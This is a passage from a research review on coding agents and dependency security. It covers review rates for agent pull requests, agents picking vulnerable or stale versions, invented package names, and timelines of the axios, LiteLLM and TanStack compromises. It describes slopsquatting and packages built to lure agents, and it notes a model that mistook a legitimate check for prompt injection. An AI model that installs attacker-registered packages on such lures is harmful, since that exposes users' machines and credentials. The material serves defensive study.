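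GitHub still tells developers to review every such change, because agents produce incomplete patches. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues instead that for most changes, including dependency updates, "agent sign-off is sufficient, and requiring more is waste". Its proposed sign-off combines test coverage, security scans and a record of the agent's reasoning.

Current evidence on repairs supports GitHub's caution. *Update from Hell* (2026) built 203 tasks from real bot pull requests in which the upgrade also required changes to the project's code. Across ten agent configurations, agents repeatedly updated some affected files and missed others. If no test covers a missed file, the change can look complete.

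The best data on human review cover all kinds of pull requests by agents. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 of these pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61 percent had no recorded review, 23 percent were reviewed only by other agents, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16 percent.

The overall figure is not enough to show that agents' pull requests escape scrutiny because agents wrote them. In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare agents' pull requests with people's, 29 percent of the agents' had no review, against 35 percent of people's. Their counts also imply that people helped review about 30 percent of agents' pull requests and 31 percent of people's. Much of the overall figure therefore reflects which projects are in the sample.

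About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2 percent of human comments on people's pull requests. Recorded reviews are an imperfect measure of attention, since a maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without writing anything.

Other studies give mixed evidence. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of merged pull requests made by people with AI help had no outside review or comment. By contrast, *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of Claude Code in which developers merged most of the agent's pull requests, but nearly half only after a person had revised them. Skipping review may lead to more maintenance later. In 182 projects, Xia (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found that each ten-percentage-point rise in the share of changes merged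 without review was associated with about 6 percent more later maintenance of agents' code. Projects that skip review may differ in other ways, so review itself may not explain all of that increase.

None of these review figures covers dependency updates separately. Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in only 1.3 percent of agents' pull requests, so reviewers could treat the few that matter here very differently without much effect on the average over all pull requests.

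### How far the results carry over

When an agent responds to an alert, its proposed fix joins the same queue as a bot's. The bot studies suggest that the project's activity, past experience and number of dependencies will still affect how soon a fix gets merged. Several draft fixes for one alert could make the queue longer.

The results are a weaker guide where projects delay updates because they break code. Developers told He and colleagues that they merged updates that passed the tests and handled the rest by hand, and agents are meant to do that manual work. Agents may speed up routine upgrades to a new major version the most. They may speed up security fixes less than their promoters expect, because Alfadel and colleagues found that failed tests explained very few of the closed pull requests for these fixes. However, some of the updates that developers made by hand may also have needed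 repairs, and the study does not count those.

The bot studies are least informative about an agent that adds a package while it builds the café's booking form. No update schedule applies, and Dependabot's three-day wait does not apply to commands the agent runs itself, though a package manager can enforce a similar delay. The agent installs the package before it opens a pull request, so merge times would not measure this exposure, which occurs even if a maintainer later rejects the change.

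A useful comparison would measure how long after each release is published people, bots and agents in the same projects first install it, and how long they then take to merge the update. It would separate security fixes, routine upgrades and newly added packages, and record whether a person examined the change before it was installed and before it was merged. None of the studies described here does this for agents.

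## Do coding agents choose worse packages and versions than people?

An agent building the café's booking form has to choose packages, and often versions, before any update schedule applies. Across 117,062 dependency changes in popular GitHub projects, agents picked versions with known flaws about one and a half times as often as people, though both did so rarely. The method of finding a version seems to matter more than whether an agent or a person uses it. Agents that check a registry for the current release usually get it, while those that write a version number from memory often pick one that is years out of date.

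These poor choices differ from installing a malicious release. The flaws in a known-vulnerable version are accidental, and a stale version (one older than the latest release) may have no known flaws. Such choices are relevant mainly to the faster-patching view, because they add to the old flaws that somebody has to repair.

### Known flaws in real pull requests

The figures on known flaws come from *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, by Singla and colleagues at Purdue University. They used the same 33,596 agent pull requests whose reviews Duma and colleagues counted, along with 6,618 pull requests by people. They classified every manifest change as an addition, a removal or a version update. For each version that a pull request introduced, they looked up only the flaws disclosed before the pull request opened, so that flaws not yet public wouldn't count against either group.

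Agents added or updated 37,574 dependencies, and 2.46 percent of them had a known flaw. People added or updated 40,110, and 1.64 percent had one, a difference of about eight per thousand. Most of these flawed choices were avoidable, because a fixed version already existed for 87 percent of the agents' and 83 percent of the people's.

The agents' flawed picks were harder to repair than people's. In 36.8 percent of cases, the nearest safe release was a new major version, compared with 12.9 percent for people. A bug-fix release was enough for only 20 percent of the agents' flawed picks, compared with 40 percent of people's. Because npm's usual version ranges exclude new major versions, the agents' flawed picks are likely to stay in place longer. One would also expect such large gaps between the chosen and safe versions if the agents recalled version numbers from old training data.

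Per thousand dependencies introduced, agents and people brought in almost the same number of critical flaws (7.7 and 7.6), but agents brought in more than twice as many high-severity flaws (16.7 against 7.1) and moderate ones (33.7 against 14.7). Critical flaws made up a smaller share of the flaws that agents introduced (12 percent against 23 percent for people) because the agents' picks contained many more flaws in total (2,418 against 1,309).

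Singla and colleagues also counted the changes that removed a known flaw by updating or dropping a package. Subtracting the changes that introduced a known flaw gives the net effect.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| All dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Changes that removed a known flaw | 826 | 1,975 |
| Changes that introduced a known flaw | 924 | 659 |
| Net effect | −98 | +1,316 |
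| Net effect per 1,000 changes | −1.8 | +20.6 |

On this count, agents left projects slightly worse off, while people left them much better off. Per thousand changes, agents introduced about 7 more flaws than people did and removed 15 or 16 fewer. Most of the gap therefore comes from agents fixing fewer flaws, and how many flaws someone fixes depends heavily on whether anyone asked for fixes. If agents had chosen versions as well as people did, they would have introduced about 617 flawed dependencies instead of 924, and their net effect would have been +209, still far below the human figure.

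### Different tasks behind the comparison

The people in this sample were clearly doing different work from the agents. They averaged nearly ten dependency changes per pull request, while agents averaged 1.6. A maintainer clearing security alerts will remove many more flaws than an agent asked for a booking form, even if both would pick the same version of the same package. Singla and colleagues did not know whether the two groups had similar tasks, and they present the human figures as context.

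Agents and people also made different mixes of changes. Version updates were 25.5 percent of agents' changes and 15.8 percent of people's. Additions were 45 percent for agents and about 47 percent for people (calculated from the published counts). The rest were removals, at 29.5 percent for agents and roughly 37 percent for people. Removing a flawed package counts as a repair, so a sample with more removals scores better.

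Changes in one pull request also tend to resemble each other. Someone who copies an old project template may add forty old packages at once, and when the rate is only 2 percent, a few such cases could shift it. The authorship labels are imperfect because a person may have told an agent which version to use, and some people may have used a model. The difference in flawed picks is plausible and fits the other evidence, but it could shrink or grow if both groups did the same work.

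The Purdue team proposes to address this with DepDec-Bench, a set of tasks in which every agent starts from the same copy of a project. In one example, the tests for reading dates fail. A good solution uses a date package the project already has, and a bad one adds another package or rewrites the date code. Other tasks require a new package, make it tempting to add an unnecessary one, or require a version change when some available releases have known flaws. Each task comes with and without an explicit policy in the prompt, to separate following a rule from showing good judgement without one. Singla and colleagues have published the design but no scores. They plan to compare agents with simple rules such as "prefer what is already installed", so comparing agents with people would still require human participants.

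Twist and Zhang studied the same collection and found that agents rarely add dependencies. Only 345 of 26,760 pull requests (1.3 percent) added any. Those 345 added 2,128 packages, an average of about six each, because a few set up whole new projects. Additions can still be 45 percent of the agents' changes because that figure is a share of all dependency additions, removals and updates, and leaves out pull requests that made none.

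The totals are harder to reconcile, because 45 percent of 53,277 changes is about 24,000 additions, eleven times what Twist and Zhang counted. Twist and Zhang covered four languages and about four-fifths of the agents' pull requests, but this narrower coverage can't explain a gap that large. The rest probably comes from how each team extracted changes from the files. Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in only nine of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, although 38 percent of those pull requests imported outside packages. The 1.3 percent figure may well be too low, so it is weak support for the claim that agents hardly ever add new packages.

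Twist and Zhang found that most of the packages agents commonly added were testing and development tools, and that agents specified a version for 75 percent of new dependencies. Earlier research on chat models had found versions in only about 9 percent of exchanges about packages. Twist and Zhang consider specifying a version good practice. It makes installations repeatable, but it improves security only if the version is safe.

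### Versions from memory and versions from a registry

Sharma and colleagues tested which versions agents choose when nobody mentions dependencies. They wrote 60 short tasks, such as setting up a Python script for heavy numerical work, around the most-downloaded packages in six ecosystems. The agent decided whether to use a package and which one. Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, attempted each task three times. Sharma and colleagues set aside the runs in which the agent never declared the expected package.

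Opus declared a stale version in 29 percent of the remaining runs and DeepSeek in 39 percent. The rates varied greatly between ecosystems.

| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Claude Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (build steps) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
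| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 | 54 of 139 |

With npm, the agents ran a command that fetches or looks up the latest release, so they didn't need to remember a version number. GitHub Actions has no such command. An action is a ready-made step that a build pipeline downloads and runs. The agent has to type the action's name and version into a configuration file, and both agents typed what they remembered, such as version 4 of the action that fetches a project's code when version 7 was current. The zero for npm rests on few runs, but Python shows the same pattern with more runs. Excluding GitHub Actions, the stale share falls to 10 percent for Opus and 22 percent for DeepSeek.

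Opus queried Maven, the main Java registry, before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek did so in 14. A lookup doesn't guarantee current information, because DeepSeek twice consulted a search index that was out of date.

Some stale choices were sensible. Both agents usually picked an old release of the Kotlin language for a project that had to run on a very old version of Java, as a careful developer would. "Stale" also covers some choices that may still receive security fixes. For example, a label such as "version 4" on a GitHub action normally follows each new release in the version 4 series. Sharma and colleagues did not measure how many stale versions had known flaws.

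They also had no human participants, and people's projects are often out of date too. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the monitoring company Datadog, which found that the median dependency in production services was 278 days behind its latest major version. But a person's choice usually becomes outdated after it is made, while an agent may choose a version that is already old.

Models that answer without any tools do much worse. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to specify a version for each package. Depending on the model, 37 to 56 percent of the tasks ended up with at least one version that had a known vulnerability. In most cases the flaw was public before the model's training data ended, so a lack of recent information can't be the whole explanation. The models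 converged on the same few popular releases, which suggests that they repeat what was common in their training code.

These rates are far above the 2.46 percent in real pull requests partly because Wang and colleagues used only packages with at least one recorded flaw. Always choosing the newest release would not have avoided every flawed version in their test. When they asked for a manifest instead, GPT-5.4 left out most version numbers, and the researchers substituted the newest release. The model supplied only about 176 versions in total, yet 281 tasks included a flawed one. In at least 105 tasks, therefore, a flawed version must have been the latest release, either because no fix existed or because the flaw database was incomplete.

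Two security companies report similar failures. *State of Dependency Management 2025*, written by Plate and Compagna (2025) for Endor Labs, reports that 49 percent of the versions agents imported had known flaws and 34 percent did not exist. Sonatype asked GPT-5 to recommend 36,870 upgrades, and 28 percent of the recommended versions did not exist, according to its *From Guesswork to Grounded*. Both companies sell tools that give agents better data, and both report large gains from such tools. Plate and Compagna report a threefold improvement in safety, and in Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, a small model with live data left fewer serious flaws than the much more expensive Opus 4.6 did without it. These findings agree in direction with the academic work, although an agent that can already query npm is a better baseline than a model with no tools.

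In Sonatype's second round of tests, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief, the best models without live data still invented about one in 16 of their recommendations. Newer models more often advised changing nothing, which reduces invented versions but leaves old flaws in place. Even the most cautious models left 800 to 900 critical and high-severity flaws. A test that counts only wrong recommendations would score this caution as an improvement.

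If memory is the problem, a check that runs as the agent writes code, such as Sharma and colleagues' YUL, should help. When the researchers repeated all their tasks with YUL on, Opus again wrote stale versions in 42 runs. After YUL blocked the first attempt, Opus switched to the latest release in 39 of those runs (93 percent), and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54 (96 percent). Prompting is less reliable. Wang and colleagues found that safety instructions made no meaningful difference, while externally supplied version limits substantially reduced flawed choices.

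The few failures had different causes. In two Opus runs, the version was in a part of the Rust manifest that YUL didn't read, and in another, the agent kept an older release for compatibility. DeepSeek failed twice because it distrusted YUL's corrections. YUL proposed releases newer than DeepSeek's training data, and in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the correction might be a prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Claude Code labels such messages as coming from a trusted check, while OpenCode returned them as an ordinary error. The corrections were legitimate, but an agent that accepted every unexplained instruction to install a different version would be easier to attack.

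YUL requires the newest release, but its results are evidence that a tool can enforce any version rule on an agent.

### References that can change later

In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) searched 4,022 agent pull requests for security smells, which are patterns that often indicate a weakness. They found at least one in 38.9 percent of the pull requests. Supply chain integrity issues made up 82.3 percent of the smells.

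The researchers' poster defines this smell as changeable tags on build actions and system images, plus tools installed for the whole machine without a fixed version. The "version 4" label on a GitHub action, for example, is a changeable tag. Whoever controls the action can point the label at different code, and every pipeline that uses it will run that code next time. The smell can therefore let in a malicious release, but it does not mean that agents were choosing dangerous packages, because in most cases the code behind the label is harmless.

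The sample also pushes the rate up, because Sakib and colleagues looked only at files where such problems concentrate, including pipeline configurations and shell scripts. Two language models did the labelling. Compared with human labels on a test set, 91 percent of the models' findings were correct, and the models found 78 percent of the smells. The study did not compare the agents' code with code written by people, who also use changeable tags and from whom the agents presumably learned to use them.

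*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found security smells in only 2.9 percent of agents' pull requests, slightly below the human rate. Claude Code's rate was slightly above the human rate, Devin's was about equal, and those of Codex, Copilot and Cursor were slightly below. The paper's list of smells covers code and has no category for dependencies, so it can't contradict the result on changeable tags. It also shows how much the overall rate depends on which files and patterns researchers count.

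People added 68 percent of the 74 genuine passwords and keys that Sakib and colleagues found in these pull requests. Reviewers and scanning tools missed 60 of the 74. These counts don't show which group leaks credentials at a higher rate, because we don't know how much each group wrote. An attacker can use leaked keys to publish a malicious release under someone else's name.

The standards in these studies conflict. If an agent installs a command-line tool without giving a version, YUL would accept it because the command fetches the latest release. Sakib and colleagues would count it as a smell because nobody can tell what the same command will fetch next month. They would accept a fixed old version, but YUL would not. For GitHub Actions, YUL met both standards by giving the agent the newest release and the fingerprint of that exact revision. The reference can't change without notice after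 that, but someone has to update it when the next fix comes out.

### Package names that do not exist

Inventing a package name is the only one of these errors that can lead directly to malicious code, because anyone can register the name and publish malware under it, an attack called slopsquatting. An invented version of a real package normally fails to install, and only the package's own publishers could release that version.

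In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models recommend packages that do not exist. They generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Of the packages that commercial models recommended, 5.2 percent did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models, which anyone can download and run. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

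Some reports of invented packages were measurement errors. Python comes with modules, such as the one for reading JSON files, that are not on PyPI because nobody needs to download them. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that counting these modules as invented raised the measured hallucination rate for Python by 7.6 percentage points under ordinary settings.

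After correcting for this, Djire and colleagues still found high rates in eight small open models, from 16.1 percent of recommended packages for the best to 47.9 percent for the worst. Larger models in the same family did better. Giving the models registry information before they answered lowered the average from 29.7 to 18.1 percent and was the best defence tested in 19 of 32 combinations of model and language, but for JavaScript it made seven of the eight models worse. Prompts that already contained made-up names raised the rates by as much as 45 points, so a mistaken tutorial or a confused request could cause the same error. The models in the study answered directly and could not test whether a package would install.

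Larger models are more accurate but still invent package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the 2025 study's prompts with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. Churilov first published higher figures, then lowered them by about a fifth after checking every name against the live registries. Many of the names first counted as invented came from correct code, because a Python package can have one name on PyPI and another in code.

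These studies did not measure an equivalent rate for people. People do mistype package names, and many look-alike packages exploit those typos. Some of the names that models invent also resemble typos. All five models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of those were one character away from the name of a real package. A mistake shared by several models is more useful to an attacker than one person's typo, because registering a single package could reach users of several companies' models.

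Unlike a model that only writes text, an agent that tries to install an unregistered package gets an error and can look for another. YUL makes this check compulsory, and it blocked a non-existent package even after Sharma and colleagues told the agent to add it without looking it up. But once an attacker registers the name, the lookup succeeds and the installation goes ahead. A package's existence is no evidence that it is safe, and some attackers write packages specifically to attract agents.

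Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered within about six months. Names that had accidentally become public were no more likely to be registered than the rest. One of the 25 had a record of malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and some of those may belong to researchers who registered the names to protect them. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware, which the registries had removed before the test.

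If an agent mentions 10,000 packages and invents 4 percent of the names, it produces 400 wrong names. If registrations were spread evenly, about four of them would exist as packages six months later, and those packages might not be harmful. That average is reassuring for an ordinary project, but attackers don't register names evenly. They can ask the same models the same questions and register the invented names that come up most often.

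## How long do malicious releases stay available, and who installs them?

Registries usually remove a malicious release of a popular package within hours. In recent cases with published times, the release stayed available for about 40 minutes to eight hours, long enough for thousands of computers to install it. Build jobs, developers' laptops and a plugin in an AI code editor have all installed such releases. The share installed by agents is unknown because nobody has published a breakdown of installations by people, build jobs, update bots and agents.

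### Attacks from September 2025 to August 2026

| Date | Packages | How the attacker gained control | Exposure window | Reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | chalk, debug and others | Phished a maintainer's login | About 2 hours | Packages with over 2 billion downloads a week | npm removed the releases |
| September and November 2025 | Shai-Hulud worm, two waves | Used credentials stolen from earlier victims | No single figure | Over 1,300 packages, including the separate Nx attack | npm removed the releases; victims replaced their keys |
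| 24 March 2026 | LiteLLM | Used a publishing token exposed through the scanner Trivy | 40 minutes to 2 hours 32 minutes (accounts differ) | 47,000 to 119,000 downloads | PyPI blocked the releases; the project replaced its tokens |
| 31 March 2026 | axios | Tricked the lead maintainer into installing malware | 2 hours 54 minutes | A package with about 100 million downloads a week | npm removed the releases; victims replaced their keys |
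| 11 May 2026 | TanStack | Abused the project's build pipeline | Hours, with no exact figure | 84 releases of 42 packages | npm removed the releases; the project repaired its pipeline |
| 4 August 2026 | keyv and others (ChainDrop worm) | Took over a maintainer's GitHub account | No published figure | 430 to 1,300 packages (counts differ) | Security companies told victims to rebuild machines and replace keys |

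The attack on chalk and debug had the widest potential reach but did almost no damage. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* (2026) reports that the attacker phished one npm maintainer and published malicious versions of those two packages and about a dozen others. These packages normally get about 24 million downloads in two hours, counting all versions. The malicious code tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments. *all to steal a couple dollars* (TheJH, 2025), a reader comment on the Linux news site LWN, quotes an estimate by the Security Alliance, a cryptocurrency security group, that the thief got about 5 cents in one currency and 20 dollars in another. The estimate dates from the day of the attack, so the final total may be higher.

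Shai-Hulud's exposure is harder to measure because it was a worm that spread from package to package with stolen credentials, so each malicious release had its own exposure window. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) counts more than 1,300 packages across Shai-Hulud's two waves and the attack on the build tool Nx, whose malicious versions were live for about four hours.

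LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use many different language models. Sources disagree about how long its two malicious versions were available and how many times they were downloaded. LiteLLM (2026) told users that the versions were live for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis of PyPI's public download logs, gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI carried out the removal, so its figure probably deserves more weight, but its report does not explain the difference. The download rates are closer than the totals, at about 1,020 a minute on FutureSearch's figures and 780 on PyPI's.

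The compromise of axios, a library for making web requests, has the clearest timeline. *Re* (Solar Designer, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quotes the post-mortem by lead maintainer Jason Saayman. Attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited Saayman to a convincing chat workspace, then to a video meeting. During the meeting, Saayman installed what looked like a missing software component, which gave the attackers access to Saayman's computer and npm account. They published the first malicious version at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, and npm removed both malicious versions at 03:15. CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* (2026), a government notice issued the next day, also traces the attack to a primary maintainer's npm account.

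Worms returned in April 2026, when a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud hit packages related to the software company SAP. In May it reached TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026). TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) reports that the attackers published all 84 malicious versions within six minutes. They got the project's build pipeline to authorise the releases, without stealing an npm token from a maintainer. The security company Snyk reported that the malware spread to Mistral AI, UiPath and other publishers within hours, according to Centraleyes' *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted Code*.

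Early counts of the packages a worm has compromised can differ by a factor of three. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more than 430. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), an article on the Russian site linux.org.ru, reports 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports more than 1,300 packages. All three articles appeared within about a day of the first malicious release, when the worm may still have been spreading.

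Other attacks that summer were much smaller. In July, Microsoft (2026) found five malicious versions of packages from AsyncAPI, a project for describing software interfaces. The attackers had published all five within about ninety minutes. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September the security company Aikido found code from an earlier Shai-Hulud worm in four npm releases, after 111 days without a sighting.

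### Noticing a release and removing it

An exposure window lasts until somebody notices the release and the registry acts. PyPI received its first report about LiteLLM 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and blocked it 1 hour 12 minutes later. The same token leak led to malicious versions of another Python package, telnyx. PyPI received the first report about telnyx after 1 hour 45 minutes and blocked it 1 hour 57 minutes later, even though PyPI has a system that automatically blocks packages when trusted reporters flag them.

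Outsiders noticed the axios release after about 40 minutes, but it stayed available for another two and a quarter hours. The attackers used the hijacked account to delete public warnings that users had posted. Another axios collaborator then drew attention to the deletions and contacted npm.

A researcher reported the attack on TanStack about 20 minutes after the malicious releases appeared, but npm does not let publishers withdraw a version that other packages depend on. The maintainers could only deprecate the releases, which attaches a warning but leaves them installable. According to TanStack, waiting for npm to remove them kept them available for hours longer.

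In each of these cases, roughly half or more of the time the malicious release was available came after someone had warned about it. That supports the pipeline view, and faster removal may be easier to achieve than faster detection.

Detection also depended partly on luck. The LiteLLM malware had a bug that crashed the machine it ran on, which FutureSearch believes is why it was noticed. The TanStack malware broke the project's tests. According to TanStack's post-mortem, a more careful attacker could have kept publishing undetected for hours longer.

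AI tools may also shorten the time to detection. Callum McMahon, who reported the LiteLLM attack to PyPI, used Claude to confirm that the malicious code was still available there, and Claude suggested which address to contact. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) links to the transcripts.

Well-known attacks on popular packages are a biased sample, because thousands of people can notice them. GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which registries removed many of the malicious versions within hours, though some took longer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a malicious release of the coding agent Cline was available for about eight hours in February 2026. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that had published eight malicious npm packages since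 August 2023. The attackers were able to continue for years, although the number of packages does not show how long each one was available.

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages rather than hijacked ones, and the registry gets 700 to 800 new projects a day. GitHub's database added more than 6,500 advisories about malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day. The short time that malicious releases stayed available in famous attacks is therefore a reasonable guide to the risk of updating `date-labels`, but a poor one to the risk of an agent adding an obscure calendar package.

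### The odds of installing a release during its window

Suppose a malicious release is available for three hours of one day. An installation of the newest version at a random time that day has a 3 in 24 chance, or 12.5 percent, of getting it. If the café's pipeline makes 20 such installations independently that day, the chance that at least one gets the malicious release is 1 − 0.875²⁰, or about 93 percent.

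If a pipeline uses a lockfile older than the attack, it can run any number of times without fetching the malicious release. The risk comes only when someone refreshes the lockfile. If that happens once every 30 days at a random time, the chance that a refresh falls within a particular three-hour window is 3 in 720, or about 0.4 percent.

| Exposure window | One fresh installation that day | Twenty fresh installations that day | Lockfile refreshed once in 30 days |
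|---|---|---|---|
| 46 minutes (shorter LiteLLM figure) | 3.2% | 48% | 0.11% |
| 2 hours (chalk and debug) | 8.3% | 82% | 0.28% |
| 2 hours 32 minutes (longer LiteLLM figure) | 10.6% | 89% | 0.35% |
| 3 hours (roughly axios) | 12.5% | 93% | 0.42% |

These figures hold only if the project uses the affected package, its version range allows the malicious release, and no cooldown applies. Installations must also be independent and equally likely at any hour, which is often not the case. An agent may run 20 installations in one hour and none for the rest of the day. That hour overlaps with a three-hour window only if it starts during the window or in the hour before it, a chance of 4 in 24. The agent's risk is then about 17 percent rather than 93 percent, so estimating agents' exposure from the number of installations alone can greatly overstate it.

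The time of day also matters. If the 20 installations happen at random times during an eight-hour working day, at least one will almost certainly fall in a three-hour window during those hours, but none will fall in a window in the middle of the night.

Lockfiles don't always prevent developers from installing a malicious release. A developer who updates a lockfile during the attack records the malicious version, and colleagues then install that version until the registry removes it. Adding a new package also means choosing a version that the lockfile hasn't recorded, as does running a tool once without adding it to a project.

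The LiteLLM compromise gives some idea of how many installations go unprotected. FutureSearch found 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88 percent of them had version ranges that allowed the malicious releases. Wide ranges are normal for libraries, so this is not evidence of carelessness, but any program that used one of those libraries needed its own lockfile to be safe. The project's official ready-to-run image, which pins every dependency, was unaffected, according to *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' notice published by the university METU.

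PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version, based on a comparison of downloads of the malicious versions with the package's usual rate of about 1,700 a minute. With FutureSearch's shorter window, the same calculation gives about 60 percent. Both estimates assume the weekly average download rate, but the attack took place on a Tuesday during European working hours. If downloads were above average then, the true share was lower.

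### People, build jobs, bots and agents

Build jobs are the best-documented installers of the malicious axios release. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes one such job in the pipeline that signs the company's Mac applications. The job downloaded and ran the malicious version while it had access to the certificate that identifies software as OpenAI's. OpenAI blamed a changeable version label in the pipeline and the lack of a minimum age for newly released packages. It concluded that the attackers probably did not get the certificate, but it replaced the certificate and told Mac users to update their applications by 8 May.

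StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for build pipelines, detected another case during a routine job for Backstage, an open-source tool for building developer portals. The job did much the same thing as the one in the previous case, but it ran in a sandbox without access to anything valuable, and the Backstage team reported no harm to the project.

Security companies also reported infections on the customer machines they monitor. NVISO's *The Axios npm supply chain incident* (2026) reports infections mainly on developers' workstations and in Docker containers (packaged environments for running software). Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* reports that at least 135 machines contacted the attackers' server during the window. eSentire found 19 affected customers among the more than 2,000 organisations it protects, with infections on Windows and Mac computers but none on the Linux machines it monitored.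 Build jobs commonly run on short-lived Linux machines without such monitoring, so these counts probably miss many infected build jobs.

The earliest infection eSentire found came four minutes after publication, and most came within the first hour. If installations had been spread evenly over time, only about a third would have come in that hour. Public warnings may have reduced later installations, and eSentire noticed connection problems with the attackers' server that could have made some infections harder to detect.

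eSentire found relatively more infections outside North America. It suggests that the window coincided with the start of the working day and with automated builds in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The working-day part of that explanation does not fit the clock, because the release appeared at 1:21 in the morning in London and 4:21 in Dubai. Scheduled builds, people working late or agents left running overnight would fit better. eSentire's account does not identify what started the installations.

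GitHub points out that an update bot can propose a new release within two hours, but nobody has published a count of the pull requests that bots opened for the malicious versions of chalk, LiteLLM or axios. Varun Sharma's account of bots spreading compromised Trivy revisions is more direct evidence.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes the clearest case involving an AI tool, an infection at FutureSearch itself. A plugin running inside Cursor, an AI code editor, brought in LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. An engineer noticed the problem and used Claude Code to help trace the cause. The account gives no sign that a language model chose LiteLLM or decided to install it. The plugin needed the package, and the installer took the newest version, as it would have for any other program.

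*Welcome to Transitive Dependency Hell*, an engineer's account reposted by Daily AI News, describes a Mac that got the malicious version of axios 20 minutes after it was published, when "the developer (or Claude)" ran a command to see a tool's help page. Security software on the Mac recorded the chain of programs involved in detail, but the published account doesn't establish whether the developer or Claude started it.

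Bloom Security's figures for the companies it studied allow a rough estimate of how often agents could be exposed. An agent that installs 70 packages a month at random times has about a 25 percent chance of installing at least one during a given three-hour window, and an agent that installs 350 has about a 77 percent chance. The share of computers infected in any one attack would be much lower, because most installations would not include the affected package and agents tend to install packages in bursts.

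These cases suggest that how far a malicious release spreads depends heavily on how many installations take the newest version of a popular package. Ordinary build jobs install the newest version without a language model, and half of the organisations in a Datadog study had used at least one dependency within a day of its release. A compromise can also spread beyond the projects that chose the package. Koi, a security company, found the malicious axios version in releases of other packages.

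Agents also could not make the earliest infections happen much sooner, since the first one came within minutes. They could still increase the total number of infections by making more fresh installations while the malicious release is available, which would matter most for a worm.

### Records that could show the agents' share

Much of the missing information probably exists, but it is scattered among registries, security companies and the makers of agents.

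- Download logs: PyPI's public logs name the program that fetched each file. FutureSearch could therefore attribute 23,142 downloads of the second malicious version to pip, Python's standard installer, and 8,901 to a newer one called uv. pip also flags requests from machines that look like build servers. But a person and an agent who run the same command look identical. For npm, even the total may be missing. TanStack's post-mortem lists the number of downloads as an open question for npm's support team.

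- Build records: A pipeline's history normally shows whether a schedule, a developer's change or a pull request started a job. Researchers could search public projects for jobs that installed axios 1.14.1 on 31 March and sort them by what started them.

- Process records: Security software often records which program started another. Companies that traced the axios malware back to npm could check whether a terminal, a code editor or an agent had started npm.

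- Agent session logs: Many agents keep a record of the commands they run. Their makers could search these records for the malicious versions and publish totals without revealing anyone's code.

Author names in a project's history are weaker evidence that an agent made a change. The TanStack attackers made their malicious change under the invented name "claude", which, according to the post-mortem, had no connection to Anthropic's model. A count based on author names would have wrongly attributed this change to an agent.

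Even a reliable count of the malicious axios installations made by agents would need to be compared with their share of all axios installations. If agents made 30 percent of both that night, they were no more likely than anyone else to get the malicious version. They could still have increased the attack's reach if people would not have made those installations themselves. Researchers could test this by following teams before and after they adopt agents and counting the installations that take the newest version.

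## Do agents with credentials create new ways in?

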